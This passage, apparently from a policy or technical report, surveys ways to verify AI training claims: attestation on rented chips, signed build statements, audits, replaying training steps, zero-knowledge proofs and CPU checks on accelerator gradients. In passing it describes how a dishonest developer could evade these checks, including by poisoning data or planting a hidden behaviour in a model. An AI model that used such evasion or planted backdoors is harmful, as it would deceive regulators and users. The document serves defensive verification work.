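Chantasantitam and colleagues turn each data record into a number and multiply the numbers together, so their order doesn't matter. In the toy arithmetic, records with the values 5, 12 and 7 give 420 mod 89 = 64 in any order. If the program reads the second record twice and skips the third, the result is 720 mod 89 = 8. Before hashing each record, the system also attaches the record's position in the data set to it, so an attacker who controls the disk can't supply one record when the program asks for another.

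They trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on a single H100. They also fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The hashing added little time to jobs like these, which run mostly on the GPU, but it slowed simple data operations much more. Calculating statistics for a large collection of books took 577 minutes with records hashed one by one from disk, compared with 332 minutes without hashing.

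A frontier run would need the same kind of evidence from thousands of accelerators training one model. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for tracking a model's history with protected hardware, leaves training across several machines to future work. The Trainium example suggests how the hosts could be joined, but the accelerators would also need a way to check each other.

PAL\*M has not run on an ordinary TPU or a Trainium chip, neither of which offers customers an equivalent of the GPU's token.

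### Renting chips and owning them

A developer that rents its chips can show others evidence signed by a separate company. If the lab in the example wants to sell its model to a bank, it can give the bank the 128 documents, and the bank can check them with AWS's published certificate.

The cloud company's ordinary business records are also useful evidence. According to Ansari, providers already collect data on the accelerators they allocate, the hours of use, the network layout and the power draw, and this kind of monitoring is deployable now. In the example, AWS's invoice would show 64 instances for 2,400 hours, which comes to 2,457,600 chip-hours at 16 chips per instance. The invoice has to be taken on trust, but it comes from the cloud operator rather than the company making the claim about the model. It may be better evidence of the number of chips than anything in the attestation documents.

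When Google trains a Gemini model on its own TPUs, it controls both the training run and the keys that sign the evidence. The same is true of Amazon when it trains a model on Trainium. A regulator who doubts either company's account of its training run therefore learns little from evidence that the company signed itself.

By signing, the company would still commit itself to a precise statement. A whistleblower or a court could later compare that statement with internal records, but only if someone had a reason to check.

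Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none had an independent technical way to verify them. An outsider who wants to check a company's account of training on its own chips therefore needs a source of evidence that the company doesn't control.

### Signed build statements and public logs

Software companies already use signed build statements. In SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a widely used security framework, the service that builds a program signs a statement about the source code and the build process. *AIBoMGen* (2026) applies this idea to machine learning with a platform that runs the training job and signs a statement about the inputs, the environment and the resulting model.

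The platform gives users no remote login and runs only approved workflows, so a user can't train one model and get a statement about another. These workflows are limited to simple classification and regression tasks. The prototype doesn't use a protected environment such as a confidential VM, although its design allows for one. The platform would be a good defence against a careless or dishonest member of a research team, but its owner could still sign a false statement.

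A sceptic can often check ordinary software by building it again and comparing hashes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* points out that this doesn't work for a trained model, because no independent party can recompute it and expect an exact match. The sceptic has to trust whoever signed the build statement, so a statement from the company that trained the model is weak evidence by itself.

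A public log of the training data could at least stop the company from later changing its account of what data it used, as Google's ledger does for software. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends putting hashes of the training data in an append-only log before training begins.

The log doesn't prove that the run used the logged data, because a company could log one data set and train on another. It could also log twenty data sets and later point to whichever one suited it, though outsiders could see the other nineteen entries. Logging still seems worth doing despite these weaknesses, because it takes little effort and makes every later check more useful.

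### Outside audits

An auditor can check things that no signature covers by visiting a data centre, counting the servers, watching the company install keys in new chips, and comparing its records with its electricity bills. If a company owns its chips, an audit like this is probably the best available evidence of how many it used.

Power use can confirm that a large cluster was busy, but it can't reliably show that the cluster was training AI, because a climate simulation can also draw a lot of power for weeks. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as AI training.

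Audits are weaker evidence about the code and data. An auditor usually sees a system for a few weeks, while a training run can last for months. The company also decides what the auditor can access. NCC Group, for example, needed Google's help to reach some of its conclusions about Private AI Compute.

Ansari argues that inspectors should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, which is more realistic than hardware that nobody can tamper with. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals and cameras this way at nuclear sites. An auditor could, for example, seal a sample of TPU servers and return at the end of the training run to check whether anyone had opened them.

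### Recomputing parts of the run

An inspector can also repeat some of the training and compare the results. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that repeating a whole run isn't a reliable test, because two valid runs of the same procedure end with different weights if they start from different random weights. But if the company has committed to a starting state and a sequence of data, a few steps of training should give nearly the same result each time. *SciCheck* therefore has the company post a blueprint of the data, architecture and settings before training, and the inspector later repeats short segments.

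The results differ slightly because computers round their arithmetic. If a chip keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) identifies the way specialised circuits add numbers as a primary source of these differences. The differences can appear between types of hardware, or on the same hardware when the work runs in a different order, and they can grow over a long run. *OVIG* (2026) also lists mixed precision and combined operations among the causes.

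*Hawkeye* deals with GPUs, so someone would have to do similar work for the arithmetic in TPUs and Trainium. TPUs may allow a simpler solution because some now run outside Google's buildings. An inspector could repeat parts of a Gemini run on the same kind of chip without using a machine that Google operates, though Google would still have made the chip. For Trainium, the inspector would probably have to use AWS's machines or accept larger rounding differences.

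*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) goes furthest in reducing the computation such checks need. At every training step, their system records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer's state (the running averages that guide each update) and a hash of the data. The fingerprint after one step has to match the one before the next, so the developer can't insert an extra update between them. The system then replays a random sample of about 1% of the steps. In their tests, it reliably detected added, removed and substituted data at the rates that earlier research had found effective for poisoning a model.

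For a model with 2 billion parameters on two GPUs, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The tests ran on NVIDIA A100 and H100 GPUs. The method works with compiled programs from JAX, a library many developers use on TPUs, so with some adaptation it could probably run on TPUs too.

Its main weakness is that the program that signs the record runs on the developer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't decipher or alter the program's scrambled code. On a rented Trn2 instance, the developer could put the signing program in an attested image, and a verifier could then rely on AWS's signature instead of that assumption. This would help a lab that rents its chips much more than it would help Amazon.

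The replays also run alongside the training, on the developer's accelerators. If altered chip firmware changed the training and the replay in the same way, their results would still match. An inspector who suspects the chips has to repeat some steps on different hardware.

Recomputation can provide good evidence about the code, settings, data and checkpoint, but not about which chips the company used. It requires access to the company's weights and data.

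### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for that access. It lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove every training step and combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. The certificate doesn't depend on the chip or its maker, so it would suit a company that trains on its own hardware.

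The problem is that such proofs can take more than 1,000 times as much work as the training itself, even for a model with only 10 million parameters, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026).

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of this computation by proving only that a committed set of weights gets a stated score on certain test sequences. This doesn't require proving each training step, but it also doesn't establish how the developer got the weights. A developer who had copied them from another company could produce an equally valid proof.

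### An independent processor beside an untrusted accelerator

Ge and colleagues also built a system for the situation Trainium and TPU users face, where the host can attest but the accelerator can't. They wanted to prove that a company had trained a model with differential privacy, which limits how much the model can reveal about any one person's data. Differential privacy adds random noise during training, which makes the model slightly worse, so a company has a reason to skip it.

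In this design, a protected environment on the CPU holds the weights, adds the noise and updates the model. Ordinary GPUs calculate the gradients, which indicate how each weight should change. The CPU can't determine from a gradient alone whether the GPU calculated it correctly. A dishonest company could secretly train a second model without noise, then return false gradients that steer the official model towards it. The CPU therefore recalculates a random sample of the gradients to check them.

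This added between 4.4% and 14.9% to the training time for language models. Doing everything on the CPU would have made training at least eight times slower. The CPU's checks must allow small rounding differences, and the company could exploit this by making every gradient slightly wrong in the same direction. Ge and colleagues limit the total error that the checks allow, so the company can't do this indefinitely.

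Cheating on fewer than 50 steps brought little benefit in the attacks tested. A company that wanted to plant a hidden behaviour in a model might need to cheat on fewer steps than one that wanted to avoid the noise.

This design could give a company that owns its chips a partly independent root of trust, because the CPU's maker would sign the evidence for the host and the host would check the accelerator. That requires a host processor made by another company, which also signs the evidence. AMD might be able to do this for a TPU 8tx host, but Google designs the processors in TPU 8t hosts, and AWS signs the host evidence on Trainium2. TPU 8t and Trainium2, the two platforms that matter most for large training runs on custom chips, therefore offer no independent signature for the host either.

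The owner of the machines can also open them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says software checks based on protected environments are quick to deploy but "probably not secure against sophisticated actors" with unrestricted physical access. It suggests these checks may still be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them.
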